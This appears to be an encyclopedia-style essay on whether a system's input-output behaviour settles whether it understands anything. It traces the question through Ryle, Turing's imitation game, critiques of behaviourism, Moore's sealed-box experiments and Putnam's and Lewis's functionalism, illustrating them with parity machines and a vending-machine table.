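# Input-output mappings and machine cognition: whether what a system does settles what it understands

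## What an input-output mapping records

An input-output mapping pairs each possible input to a system with the output the system gives. A pocket calculator has one (keystrokes in, digits out), and so does a chess program or a chatbot. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over how much of a mind such a mapping could capture. Suppose a machine could reply to anything anyone might type with something a thoughtful person could have said. Some hold that no question about its intelligence would remain, because intelligence consists in what one does or would do. Others hold that the replies are only evidence of intelligence, which depends on the process that produces them. The two main examples in the argument are the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person through a text conversation, and an imaginary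 machine that would pass the test by looking up every reply in a stored table. The argument now also applies to real machines called language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to answer and act.

The dispute is hard to follow without separating three descriptions of a system. The mapping is the list of inputs with their outputs. The algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to its output. The mechanism is whatever carries out those steps. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) follow philosophers of science in defining a mechanism as an organised system of components whose activities and interactions produce some phenomenon. In a neural network, the relevant components are usually only part of the network, and researchers call that part a circuit.

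In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig call the mapping from everything a machine has perceived to its next action the "agent function", the code that implements it the "agent program", and the computer with its sensors and motors the "architecture". They write that someone who specifies the action for every possible history of perceptions has said "more or less everything there is to say about the agent". But they also call the resulting table an external characterisation, which an experimenter could in principle compile by trying every input without opening the machine. Most of the book then deals with programs.

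Treating a mapping as a complete object in its own right comes from mathematics. On the modern definition, a function is a set of input-output pairs with exactly one output for each input, so two functions with the same pairs are the same function. Taylor's *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* credits the definition to Dirichlet in 1829 and says that until 1870 mathematicians thought it far too general to be useful. The rival idea, that a function is a rule for working something out, is still used in the lambda calculus, a notation for computing with functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the example of "add one" and "add two, then subtract one", which are different rules but identical sets of pairs, because they yield the same result for every number.

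### One mapping, many procedures

An input-output mapping for whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s has one row for each possible string. For two bits it has four rows, with 00 and 11 mapped to no and 01 and 10 mapped to yes. Each extra bit doubles the number of rows, so strings of n bits need 2^n rows. At 64 bits that is about 1.8 × 10^19. Storing only the yes-or-no column, at one bit per row, would take about 2.3 billion gigabytes, and checking every row at a billion rows per second would take about 585 years.

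Another machine stores only one bit, which starts at 0, and reads the string from left to right. It flips the bit when it reads a 1, leaves it alone when it reads a 0, and outputs yes at the end if the bit is 1. On the string 1101, the stored bit goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, stays at 0 and ends at 1, so the machine correctly outputs yes for a string with three 1s. A different machine could count the 1s, which takes seven bits of memory for a 64-bit string, and then check whether the total is even.

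All these machines have the same mapping on 64-bit strings, as long as running time doesn't count as part of the output. This makes them input-output equivalent on those strings.

The flipping procedure does not determine what the machine is made of either. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, describes an odd-or-even machine with two internal states and points out that these could be realised by electronics, by gears and pulleys, or by two people, each in charge of one state. But not every physical system qualifies. Block imagines someone who shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice and afterwards matches the bucket's successive physical conditions to the machine's states, and the heat it exchanges with its surroundings to the words "Odd" and "Even". The matching fits everything that happened, but the bucket is still not an odd-or-even machine. Describing something as one also means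 claiming that a different input would have led to the output and state that the table lists for that input.

The idea of two systems having the same mapping is exact, unlike the idea of their running the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise criterion could capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In one version, each step divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder; in the other, each step subtracts the smaller from the larger. For 21 and 6, the dividing version takes two steps and the subtracting version four, and both arrive at 3. But on a Turing machine (a minimal theoretical model of a computer) that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly,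 so the difference disappears. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, calls it a subjective decision whether two programs are essentially the same. So anyone who claims that two systems run the same algorithm, or different ones, has to choose the level of detail at which to compare them.

A different difficulty with the mapping is that, as Yanofsky also notes, no general method can determine whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function. Exhaustive checking would settle the question for strings of a fixed length, but it would take resources on the scale just given.

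### Systems with a memory

So far each string has arrived whole, but Block's machine takes in one symbol at a time and responds after each, which changes the form of the mapping. Given the inputs 1, 1, 1, it outputs "Odd", "Even", "Odd". Pairing each single input with an output would be inconsistent, since 1 would go with both words. The mapping must therefore pair each output with the whole input history, so that the history 1 goes with "Odd", the history 1, 1 with "Even", and so on. Russell and Norvig define the agent function over complete histories for this reason, although the program receives only the current input and has to store whatever it needs from earlier inputs.

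A table that lists an output for every input history can be very long. If a system can receive any of P inputs at each step and runs for T steps, the table has P + P^2 + … + P^T rows. With binary inputs and 64 steps, that is about 3.7 × 10^19 rows. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would have at least 10^150 rows, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. If a system acts partly at random, the table lists a probability for every possible output after each history instead of a single output.

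A language model fits this pattern closely. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then chooses a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The input is the history, meaning all the text so far, and the mapping is from texts to probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of twenty tokens, roughly the length of a sentence.

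### The full profile, the sample and the family

"The set of possible mappings" of a machine can mean two different things. It can mean the full input-output profile of one finished system, which lists its output for every possible input, including inputs that will never occur. The flipping machine, for example, has an output for every 64-bit string, though nobody will ever give it more than a tiny fraction of them. The phrase can also mean the family of functions that a system could learn to compute. The simplest kind of artificial neuron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes when the sum passes a threshold. With four bits as input, it can compute 1,882 different yes-or-no functions, depending on its weights and threshold. Odd-or-even is not one of them, so no amount of training will make the neuron compute it.

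Training selects one member of the family, and once the weights are fixed the system has one profile. Millière and Buckner similarly divide the evidence about language models into properties of the untrained model and properties of the trained one. The first group includes architecture, training data and training objective, which bear on what the model could learn. The second includes behaviour and internal processing. If a system goes on learning in use, the boundary is partly a matter of convention, because one can count the lessons as part of the input history.

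A tester never sees the full profile of anything much larger than a toy, and even in a toy, a sample leaves much open. There are 16 four-bit strings, and a yes-or-no function assigns one of two outputs to each, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 such functions. Suppose a tester has tried ten strings and every output agrees with odd-or-even. Six strings remain, so 2^6 = 64 functions still fit, namely odd-or-even itself and 63 others that differ from it on at least one untried string. For any one untried string, 32 of the 64 give yes and 32 give no, so the ten observations by themselves carry no information about its output. Even after fifteen strings, two functions still fit.

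An assumption about the kind of system under test narrows the possible functions. If the tester can assume that only the number of 1s matters, and not their positions, then only 32 functions are possible, and testing five strings, one for each number of 1s from zero to four, is enough to identify the right one.

The revised text of Block's article contains a less artificial case, a table for an odd-or-even machine that accepts 0s as well as 1s. Block concedes that the machine wrongly outputs "Odd" if the first input is a 0, but says that its outputs will be correct after the first 1. In fact, the table also yields "Odd" after the inputs 1, 1, 0, which include two 1s. A tester who fed the machine only 1s would never find the fault.

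### Function and functional role

Odd-or-even is a function in the mathematical sense. In another sense, the function of the stored bit is to keep the running tally. Block illustrates this second sense with the carburettor, which is whatever mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine, and the kidney, which biologists define by its part in filtering the blood and keeping certain chemicals in balance. A part or state within a larger system has a functional role, which depends on what affects that part or state and what it affects.

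The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism describes it as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is its role in the cognitive system it belongs to. This differs from the claim that a mind is an input-output mapping. The two are easy to confuse because both use tables and the word "function", which in functionalism refers to a role. The table for Block's machine gives an output and a next state for each combination of input and internal state, whereas an input-output mapping has no entries for states. A stored list of 2^64 answers would reproduce every output of the flipping machine without containing any part that does what the flipping bit does.

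### Understanding as a relation

Whether a system with a given mapping understands anything depends on what understanding is, and there is no agreed definition. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues propose a neutral form for the question: does system S understand target T? T might be English syntax, the meanings of words, or a particular person. S might be language models as a class, one trained model with frozen weights, that model with access to tools such as the internet, or a larger unit made up of the model and the human who prompts it. The choice of S also determines which mapping is under discussion, since a model that can search the internet gives different outputs from the same model without that access.

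Chen and colleagues then separate two questions to which performance might matter. The constitutive question is what understanding consists in, and the evidential question is what observations would give good reason to attribute it. Their example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP retrieves stored measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. This formula ignores air resistance, and EQUATION gets 76%. Two imaginary scientists accept all these facts but rank the programs differently. Dr Benchmark, for whom the score at least partly constitutes understanding, ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode treats the score only as indirect evidence and ranks EQUATION higher, because its internal structure captures something about the process that generated the data.

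Chen and colleagues call accounts that follow Dr Decode "model-based" and those that follow Dr Benchmark "ability-based". Model-based accounts hold that understanding consists in having the right representations, algorithms or other internal properties. Some philosophers add a requirement to either kind of account, such as that the system's states have the right causal history with the target, or that the system have certain subjective experiences. Others combine the two kinds. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) requires a system to have an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in the target and has stable links to it, and also requires that the model support reliable prediction.

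An ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP. EQUATION can make a prediction for a time missing from the stored measurements, while LOOK-UP cannot, and one may well count that as the ability that matters. The example therefore varies both internal structure and coverage, so the programs' full input-output mappings differ. The odd-or-even machines come closer to isolating structure. If inputs never exceed 64 bits, the giant table and the flipping bit give the same output for every input. Anyone who holds that understanding consists wholly in what a system would output must treat them alike, but someone with a model-based account can distinguish them.

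Answering the constitutive question does not settle the evidential one. Someone who thinks understanding consists in an internal model may still rely on behaviour as the best available sign of it, much as law examiners rely on the bar exam. Someone who thinks understanding consists in abilities may still have good reason to examine the machine's internal workings, because tests cover only a sample of the rows in the mapping, and knowing the procedure would help predict the rest. On either view, an inference from a test result can be wrong. Millière and Buckner explain how, using cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence. A model may succeed without the competence because it met the test items in training or because superficial patterns happen to match the correct answers, and it may fail despite having the competence because of an unrelated demand of the task.

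## Mind as behaviour: Ryle, Turing and the first objections, 1949 to 1963

Descartes took sensible answers as a sign of reason, which he thought belonged to an immaterial soul. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he allows that a machine might utter words, even words that fit what someone has just done to its body. But he finds it inconceivable that a machine could answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes this passage as a forerunner of Turing's idea.

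The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked this picture in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), calling it the dogma of the ghost in the machine. He denied that mental words refer to private events that cause public behaviour, and argued that most of them describe what a person is able, liable or inclined to do. His model was brittleness. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if something struck it. Block (1981) stresses in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that, for Ryle, brittleness is only the fact that the glass breaks easily, not a cause of the breaking. In the same way, to say that someone is in pain is to say what that person would do in various circumstances.

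A single word about the mind can cover many different things a person would do. Ryle's example is the belief that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this will tell others so, agree when they say it, skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. Some of these, such as imagining accidents, are not public behaviour, so Ryle was a less strict behaviourist than his reputation suggests. He expected critics to call the book behaviourist and thought the label harmless.

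Ryle also answered the worry that good performance may be a fluke. A marksman who hits the bull's-eye once may be lucky or skilled, and the shot alone cannot show which. To find out, observers consider more shots, his record and the advice he gives to the person beside him, rather than look for a hidden mental act that came before the shot. In an input-output mapping, one shot is a single row, while the skill is a pattern across many rows, including rows that nobody will ever try. For Ryle, then, behaviour settles the constitutive question of what a skill is, and the only evidential problem is that observers see a small sample of it.

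Ryle's main argument was a regress. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule, which can itself be done well or badly, would require consulting another, and so on without end. Some intelligent acts must therefore be intelligent because of how the person carries them out. This counts against the idea that deliberate thinking precedes every clever action, but not against the idea that intelligence depends on some other kind of internal process. The bit-flipping machine follows a procedure without first consulting anything, so no regress begins.

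### Turing's game

A year after Ryle's book, the mathematician Alan Turing published the most famous proposal for judging a machine by its behaviour. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing refuses to answer it by studying how people use the words, which he thinks would amount to an opinion poll, and replaces it with a question about a game.

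In the original version of the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. On the standard reading, the machine now has to pass for a human being of either sex. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, points out in an introduction to the article that the version with the man and the woman still matters, because it sets the error rate that the machine has to reach.

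Typed messages hide the players' voices and appearances, but the interrogator may ask about anything. In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer given after about 30 seconds is 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing well would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

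A machine can win the game by giving the right sort of answer to the questions it actually receives, which takes much less than matching the full input-output profile of some human being. Turing illustrates this with the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what figure an analyser would give for π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

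Turing also knew that a sample of outputs may reveal little about the program that produced them. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. Trying all 10^16 inputs at two seconds each would take about 630 million years. He aimed the example at people who infer, from the failure to find laws of human behaviour, that none exist.

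Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The Manchester computer could store only about 165,000 digits. The 70% figure is a prediction about the year 2000, while the pass mark is still the error rate in the game with the man and the woman. Turing considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

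### The oral examination and the polite convention

Turing answers nine objections in the paper. The one most relevant to input-output mappings came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. If Jefferson was right, no output would be enough to show that a machine equals a brain.

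Turing replies that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and that the same would be true of other people. Instead of arguing about this forever, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing then compares the game to a viva voce, an oral exam that teachers use to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his sample, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The writer says it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the writer answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Jefferson had called the artificial signalling of feelings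 by a machine "an easy contrivance". Turing thinks that description suits a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, but doubts that Jefferson would apply it to a machine that could keep up answers like these.

The comparison with an examination is the stronger part of this reply. Follow-up questions test parts of the mapping that a recording doesn't have, so good answers are evidence against mere recitation, whatever understanding turns out to be. The appeal to the polite convention is weaker, because people rely on more than behaviour when they extend it to one another. They know that other people have brains and childhoods much like their own, and that a digital computer has neither. Turing must therefore also assume that such likenesses matter little. He grants that consciousness is mysterious and says only that one need not solve the mystery to answer his question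 about the game.

In January 1952 BBC radio broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing now described a jury that questions one hidden player at a time, usually without knowing whether it is a machine or a man. A machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury, who should not be experts on machines. Turing suggested calling such machines "Grade A", to leave open whether they think.

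Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed that it would take "at least 100 years". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses this reply to correct the popular belief that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. His earlier forecast for 2000 is compatible with this reply, because it concerned five minutes of questions from an average interrogator, who would still be right up to 70% of the time.

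The speakers also discussed whether the method behind an answer matters. Newman described a program that finds trains from London to Manchester by checking every train in the timetable. He called the method dull and plodding, but said that under Turing's rules one may not "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". The answers only have to be correct and reasonably quick. Turing admitted that when people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they stop regarding it as thinking and call it "unimaginative donkey-work". Newman compared this to looking at the mosaics in Ravenna through binoculars and announcing that they are only coloured stones and cement.

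### What a pass would show

Commentators still disagree about what Turing thought success in the game would establish. Andrew Hodges, his biographer, and the cognitive scientist Robert French say he was giving an operational definition, one that defines thinking by a measurement, in this case doing well in the game. Turing does replace the question about thinking with the game, and he calls success a "criterion". But an operational definition makes the measuring instrument infallible, as Block points out. Under such a definition, nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason.

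Turing himself asks a very similar question, whether machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does. He calls this a very strong objection, and replies only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well. In the broadcast he said he didn't want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head.

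Copeland concludes that passing Turing's test is arguably a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one. The same view appears in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science and in McDermott (2013), *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. McDermott adds that Turing had designed a chess program, so he must have believed that a program could act intelligently without being able to talk. The texts support "not necessary" more directly than "sufficient", since Turing said in the broadcast that asking whether a machine could pass is not the same as asking whether machines think. Copeland also limits the claim to the actual world, whereas a definition would have to hold in every possible world, including one with a computer big enough to store every conversation. With that limit, passing could be a reliable sign of thinking without being what thinking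 consists in.

The philosopher James Moor treats the test only as a source of evidence. In his view, a machine that passed a rigorous test would give people good enough evidence to infer that it was intelligent, though later evidence could overturn the inference. The comparison with an oral examination fits this view well, because examiners hold one to discover something about the student. Turing's 1952 stipulation that each jury should judge many times also fits. Proudfoot, who quotes Moor in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, objects that Turing was also interested in the nature of intelligence. On Moor's reading, the test reveals nothing about that nature except that success indicates intelligence.

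Proudfoot's own interpretation rests on a report Turing wrote in 1948. It describes an experiment in which a poor chess player plays either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of rules that someone works through by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing introduces the experiment by calling intelligence an "emotional concept". He says that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that a person who had worked out its rules might see no intelligence where someone else did. Proudfoot infers that for Turing there is no fact about whether a machine is intelligent apart from how observers respond to it, so the interrogator's mistake is part of what makes the machine intelligent.

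The remark about donkey-work also supports this reading. But the 1948 passage gives the properties of the object as much weight as the observer's state of mind, and it concerns what people regard as intelligent, which may differ from what is intelligent. In 1952 Turing said only that one "might be tempted" to define thinking as the mental processes that people don't understand. Proudfoot's reading therefore goes further than Turing's words require, though it does not contradict them as plainly as the operational reading does.

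### Why philosophers gave up behaviourism

Between 1957 and 1963 several critics argued that behaviourism was wrong about people, whatever one thought about machines. In separate books of 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued that a belief or desire leads to particular behaviour only in combination with other mental states. In Block's example, a behaviourist might say that wanting an ice cream cone consists in being disposed to take one when it is offered. But a person who wants a cone will take it only if she recognises it as one, does not suspect that it is, say, a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, and has no stronger conflicting desire, such as a wish not to owe anyone a favour. Ryle's skater raises the same problem, because someone who believes that the ice is thin and wants to drown will not skate warily.

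The behaviourist can add a clause about the skater's desires, but then has to define those desires, and their effects on behaviour depend on the skater's beliefs. So no mental word translates into behaviour on its own. The behaviourist could instead define all of a person's mental states together, by everything the person would do. But different combinations of states might lead to the same behaviour. Block contrasts someone who is in pain and has normal preferences with someone who is in no pain but has an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain. If their behaviour would match in every possible situation, even a full input-output profile does not settle which of them is in pain. A behaviourist could reply that there is then no real difference between them.

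Hilary Putnam's "Brains and Behavior" (1963) attacked that reply with an imaginary community. Its members, the super-spartans, feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, although they will calmly mention that something hurts. The super-super-spartans don't even talk about pain. Putnam stipulates that they consistently lack every disposition a behaviourist would associate with pain, so none of these dispositions can be necessary for it. People who perfectly pretend to be in pain show that no such disposition is sufficient either.

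A behaviourist may object that the story assumes what Putnam needs to prove, namely that pain can exist without any tendency to show it. Putnam answered that the story contains no contradiction and that evidence could even support it. Scientists might learn to read people's unspoken thoughts from waves the brain gives off, and then find complaints about pain in the super-super-spartans' thoughts. The example doesn't prove that such a community could exist, but it makes it hard to claim that the word "pain" simply means a tendency to behave in certain ways.

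A less exotic case is a paralysed patient, who can be in pain and do nothing about it, as could a brain kept alive in a vat. A behaviourist can reply that the patient would cry out if her muscles worked. This keeps pain connected to behaviour, but it brings in the condition of her body. Block uses this to distinguish a disposition from a capacity. To a first approximation, an input-output mapping is enough to specify a disposition, but specifying a capacity takes statements of the form "given this input and this internal state, the system produces that output". The paralysed patient has lost the disposition but kept the capacity. The behaviourist must therefore include internal states, but can describe them in physiological terms, without mentioning beliefs or pains.

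The linguist Noam Chomsky criticised a different project from Ryle's in his 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior* by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Whereas Ryle wanted to say what mental words mean, Skinner wanted to explain what people say in terms of the stimuli around them and reinforcement, the process by which a rat presses a lever more often after presses that bring food. Chomsky argued that these terms have a clear meaning in the laboratory but lose it when Skinner applies them to conversation. Skinner suggested that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky replied that the viewer might equally have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. The psychologist has to hear the remark before deciding which property was the stimulus, and so cannot use the stimulus to predict the remark. People also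 constantly produce and understand sentences they have never met before. Chomsky concluded that predicting what a speaker will do requires knowing about the speaker's internal structure and how it processes input.

The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale replied for the behaviourists in 1970, arguing that much of Chomsky's review attacked doctrines Skinner did not hold, such as the theory that reinforcement works by reducing a drive like hunger. Even if Chomsky was right about Skinner, his argument concerns what a science of language has to explain, and it counts against theories that pair each remark with something in the speaker's surroundings. A mapping from whole input histories to outputs escapes that criticism, because it lists what the speaker would say about the painting after any given history, but it would not explain why the speaker says it. A follower of Ryle could accept that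 linguists must describe an internal grammar while still holding that knowing a language consists in being able to speak and understand it.

Block accepts the arguments from Chisholm and Geach, from Putnam and from paralysis as decisive against behaviourist accounts of belief, desire and pain. But he argues that against a behaviourist account of intelligence, they show only that intelligent behaviour is not necessary for intelligence. An intelligent machine might act stupidly because its program made it believe that acting intelligently was against its interests. It is harder to show that intelligent behaviour is not sufficient, because Putnam's argument about perfect pretence is difficult to apply to intelligence. A person who isn't in pain can pretend to be, but pretending perfectly to be intelligent would itself seem to take intelligence. It is also hard to name a combination of mental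 states that leaves out intelligence and still produces sensible answers to everything.

Block then gives the behaviourist the best position he can find, which is that conversational intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. Because this definition requires only the capacity, it counts people who are paralysed or who hide their intelligence as intelligent. None of the earlier objections shows that something could have the capacity and lack intelligence, so Block needs a new counterexample to refute the definition. He proposes a machine that finds every reply in a stored table.

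## Mental states as states of a program: functionalism and its critics, 1956 to 1980

The critics of behaviourism held that what people do depends on their internal states. In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward F. Moore worked out much of what a tester could learn about such states from behaviour alone, for machines with a finite number of them. He imagined an experimenter who can't open a box but can feed symbols into it and read the symbols that come out.

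### Experiments on a sealed box

Suppose two boxes take in 0s and 1s. After each input, a box turns its lamp on if the number of 1s so far is odd, and off if it is even. The first box works like the bit-flipping machine, with its two states labelled Even (where it starts) and Odd. The second box counts the 1s modulo 4, keeping only the remainder after division by 4. It has four states, numbered 0 to 3. It starts in state 0, and each 1 moves it up one state, or from state 3 back to state 0. Its lamp is on in states 1 and 3. An input of 0 leaves both boxes as they are.

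| Input | First box | Second box | Both lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Even | 0 | off |
| 1 | Odd | 1 | on |
| 1 | Even | 2 | off |
| 0 | Even | 2 | off |
| 1 | Odd | 3 | on |
| 1 | Even | 0 | off |

An experimenter cannot distinguish the boxes by giving them inputs and watching their lamps. The first box starts in Even and the second in an even-numbered state. Each 1 switches the first box between Even and Odd and the second between even-numbered and odd-numbered states, so the lamps agree for a string of any length. The boxes still differ inside, because the second needs two bits of memory and its lamp shows only the lower one. The upper bit changes at every second 1 but never affects the lamp, so an experimenter could find it only by opening the box.

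Moore called two states indistinguishable if a machine started in either would give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. States 0 and 2 of the second box are indistinguishable, and so are 1 and 3. Moore considered machines that can get from any state to any other. He proved that among all such machines with the same input-output behaviour, exactly one has the fewest states, apart from differences in labelling, and that no two of its states are indistinguishable. In this example, that machine is the first box. At best, input-output experiments identify the smallest machine that fits the observed behaviour, and they cannot reveal any redundant states.

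Even that requires a limit on the number of states. Without one, a machine could behave as expected through any finite series of tests and differently afterwards. A box might report odd and even correctly for a million inputs and then leave its lamp off permanently. But it would need at least a million states to keep count, so a tester who knows that the box has at most four states can rule out this behavior.

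With a limit on the number of states, the tests can be short. If two states of an n-state machine can be distinguished, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will do it. The proof starts with all the states in one group and, in each round, splits any group whose members one more input would separate. Once a round produces no split, no later round will. Each round before that adds at least one group, and n states can form at most n groups, so at most n − 1 rounds produce a split. Two boxes, one with two states and one with four, can be treated as a single six-state machine, so five inputs are enough. A tester who runs both boxes from the start on all 32 strings of five inputs and finds no difference has proved that they agree on strings of every length.

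Testing can take many trials even when the number of states is limited. A lock that opens on one particular string of 20 bits needs only 21 states, one for each number of correct digits so far. But there are 1,048,576 possible strings, and a tester may have to try all of them to tell the lock from a dummy that never opens.

A tester who can't restart the machine may be unable to find out which state it started in. Imagine a machine with states P, Q and R. Input *a* makes it flash only if it is in P, input *b* only if it is in Q, and either input then sends it to P. Any two of the states can be told apart, since *a* separates P from the others and *b* separates Q from R. But if the tester begins with *a* and sees no flash, the machine was in Q or R and is now in P either way, so no later test can reveal which. If the tester begins with *b* and sees no flash, the same doubt remains about P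 and R. Moore compared this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. People resemble this machine in one respect, because answering a question changes them.

### Putnam's machine tables

In "Minds and Machines" (1960), Hilary Putnam drew an analogy between people's mental states and the logical states of Turing machines, which are the states a machine's program refers to, whatever the hardware. According to Richard Rorty's *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014), Putnam also used the analogy to explain how a machine could have something like the privacy of mental life. By 1967 he had turned the analogy into a hypothesis about what mental states are, which philosophers came to call machine functionalism.

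The central idea of machine functionalism is that a mind has a machine table like the one for Block's odd-or-even machine, with entries for internal states as well as inputs. *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) gives the table for a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
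| Dime | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

A customer who inserts a nickel and then a dime gets nothing after the first coin, and a Coke and a nickel in change after the second. As a caricature of the theory, one could call S1 a desire for a dime and S2 a desire for a nickel, although no functionalist thinks a vending machine wants anything. The table specifies only how the machine gets into S2 and what happens next. A machine made of levers or transistors could therefore have these states, and so could something nonphysical.

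A person's table would be vastly larger. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) also allows it to list probabilities instead of fixed outputs and next states. On his hypothesis, an organism can feel pain if it has the right kind of table, and it is in pain when it receives inputs from a certain subset. He could describe the right kind of table only roughly. It must give the organism something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience. The organism must also have sensors that normally signal damage to its body, and it must rank their signals as very undesirable. Merely having a table is not enough. Putnam accepted that everything has one under some description, and later critics developed this idea into an argument that any object runs any program.

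Putnam presented this as an empirical hypothesis, like the claim that water is H2O, and not as an analysis of the word "pain". The main rival theory identified pain with a physical and chemical state of the brain. This required the same kind of state to occur in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam admitted that evolution might have produced such a state more than once, as it produced very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals. But the rival theory makes the same claim about every mental state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had different physical bases in two species. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that scientists would find such a case.

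### Definition by causal role

David Lewis reached a related view from the ordinary meanings of mental words. As Block reports, Lewis's 1972 paper starts from platitudes about the mind, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Suppose, absurdly, that there were only three of them: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "Ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. Lewis's method, which he adapted from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, replaces the mental words with variables:

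*x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both F₂ and the utterance "Ouch", F₂ causes brow wrinkling, and x is in F₁.*

The right-hand side of the definition no longer contains the words "pain" and "worry", and refers only to inputs, outputs and causal relations. Lewis's method answers Chisholm and Geach's objection to behaviourism because it defines all the states together and includes their effects on one another. Since some platitudes may be false, he required only that most of them be true.

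Lewis and Putnam disagreed about what the word "pain" refers to. Putnam thought it refers to the functional state itself, while Lewis thought it refers to whatever occupies the causal role, which is a brain state in people and might be a circuit state in a robot. Block compares "pain" on Lewis's view to "the winning number", which may refer to 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. The two numbers don't need to share any feature that made them win.

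The three-line theory of pain is too weak. As Block points out, someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "Ouch" and two internal states in the right causal order, and it would feel nothing. Functionalists have to bet that anything satisfying some much richer theory would feel pain.

### Where functionalism parts from behaviourism

According to *Troubles with Functionalism*, behaviourists hold that a system has a given desire if and only if certain statements of the form "given input I, it will emit output O" are true of it. Functionalists hold that the system must also have internal states with the right causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another, so the same input-output statements can be true of two systems when only one has the desire.

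The boxes show how this can happen, although neither has a mind. Any state that requires the full four-state organisation can exist only in the second box, because the first doesn't distinguish two 1s from four. But if "0 or 2" counts as one state and "1 or 3" as another, the second box also satisfies the two-state table, so any state that requires only the two-state organisation is present in both boxes. To know whether two equivalent systems share a mental state, a functionalist has to know which table, at which level of detail, defines that state.

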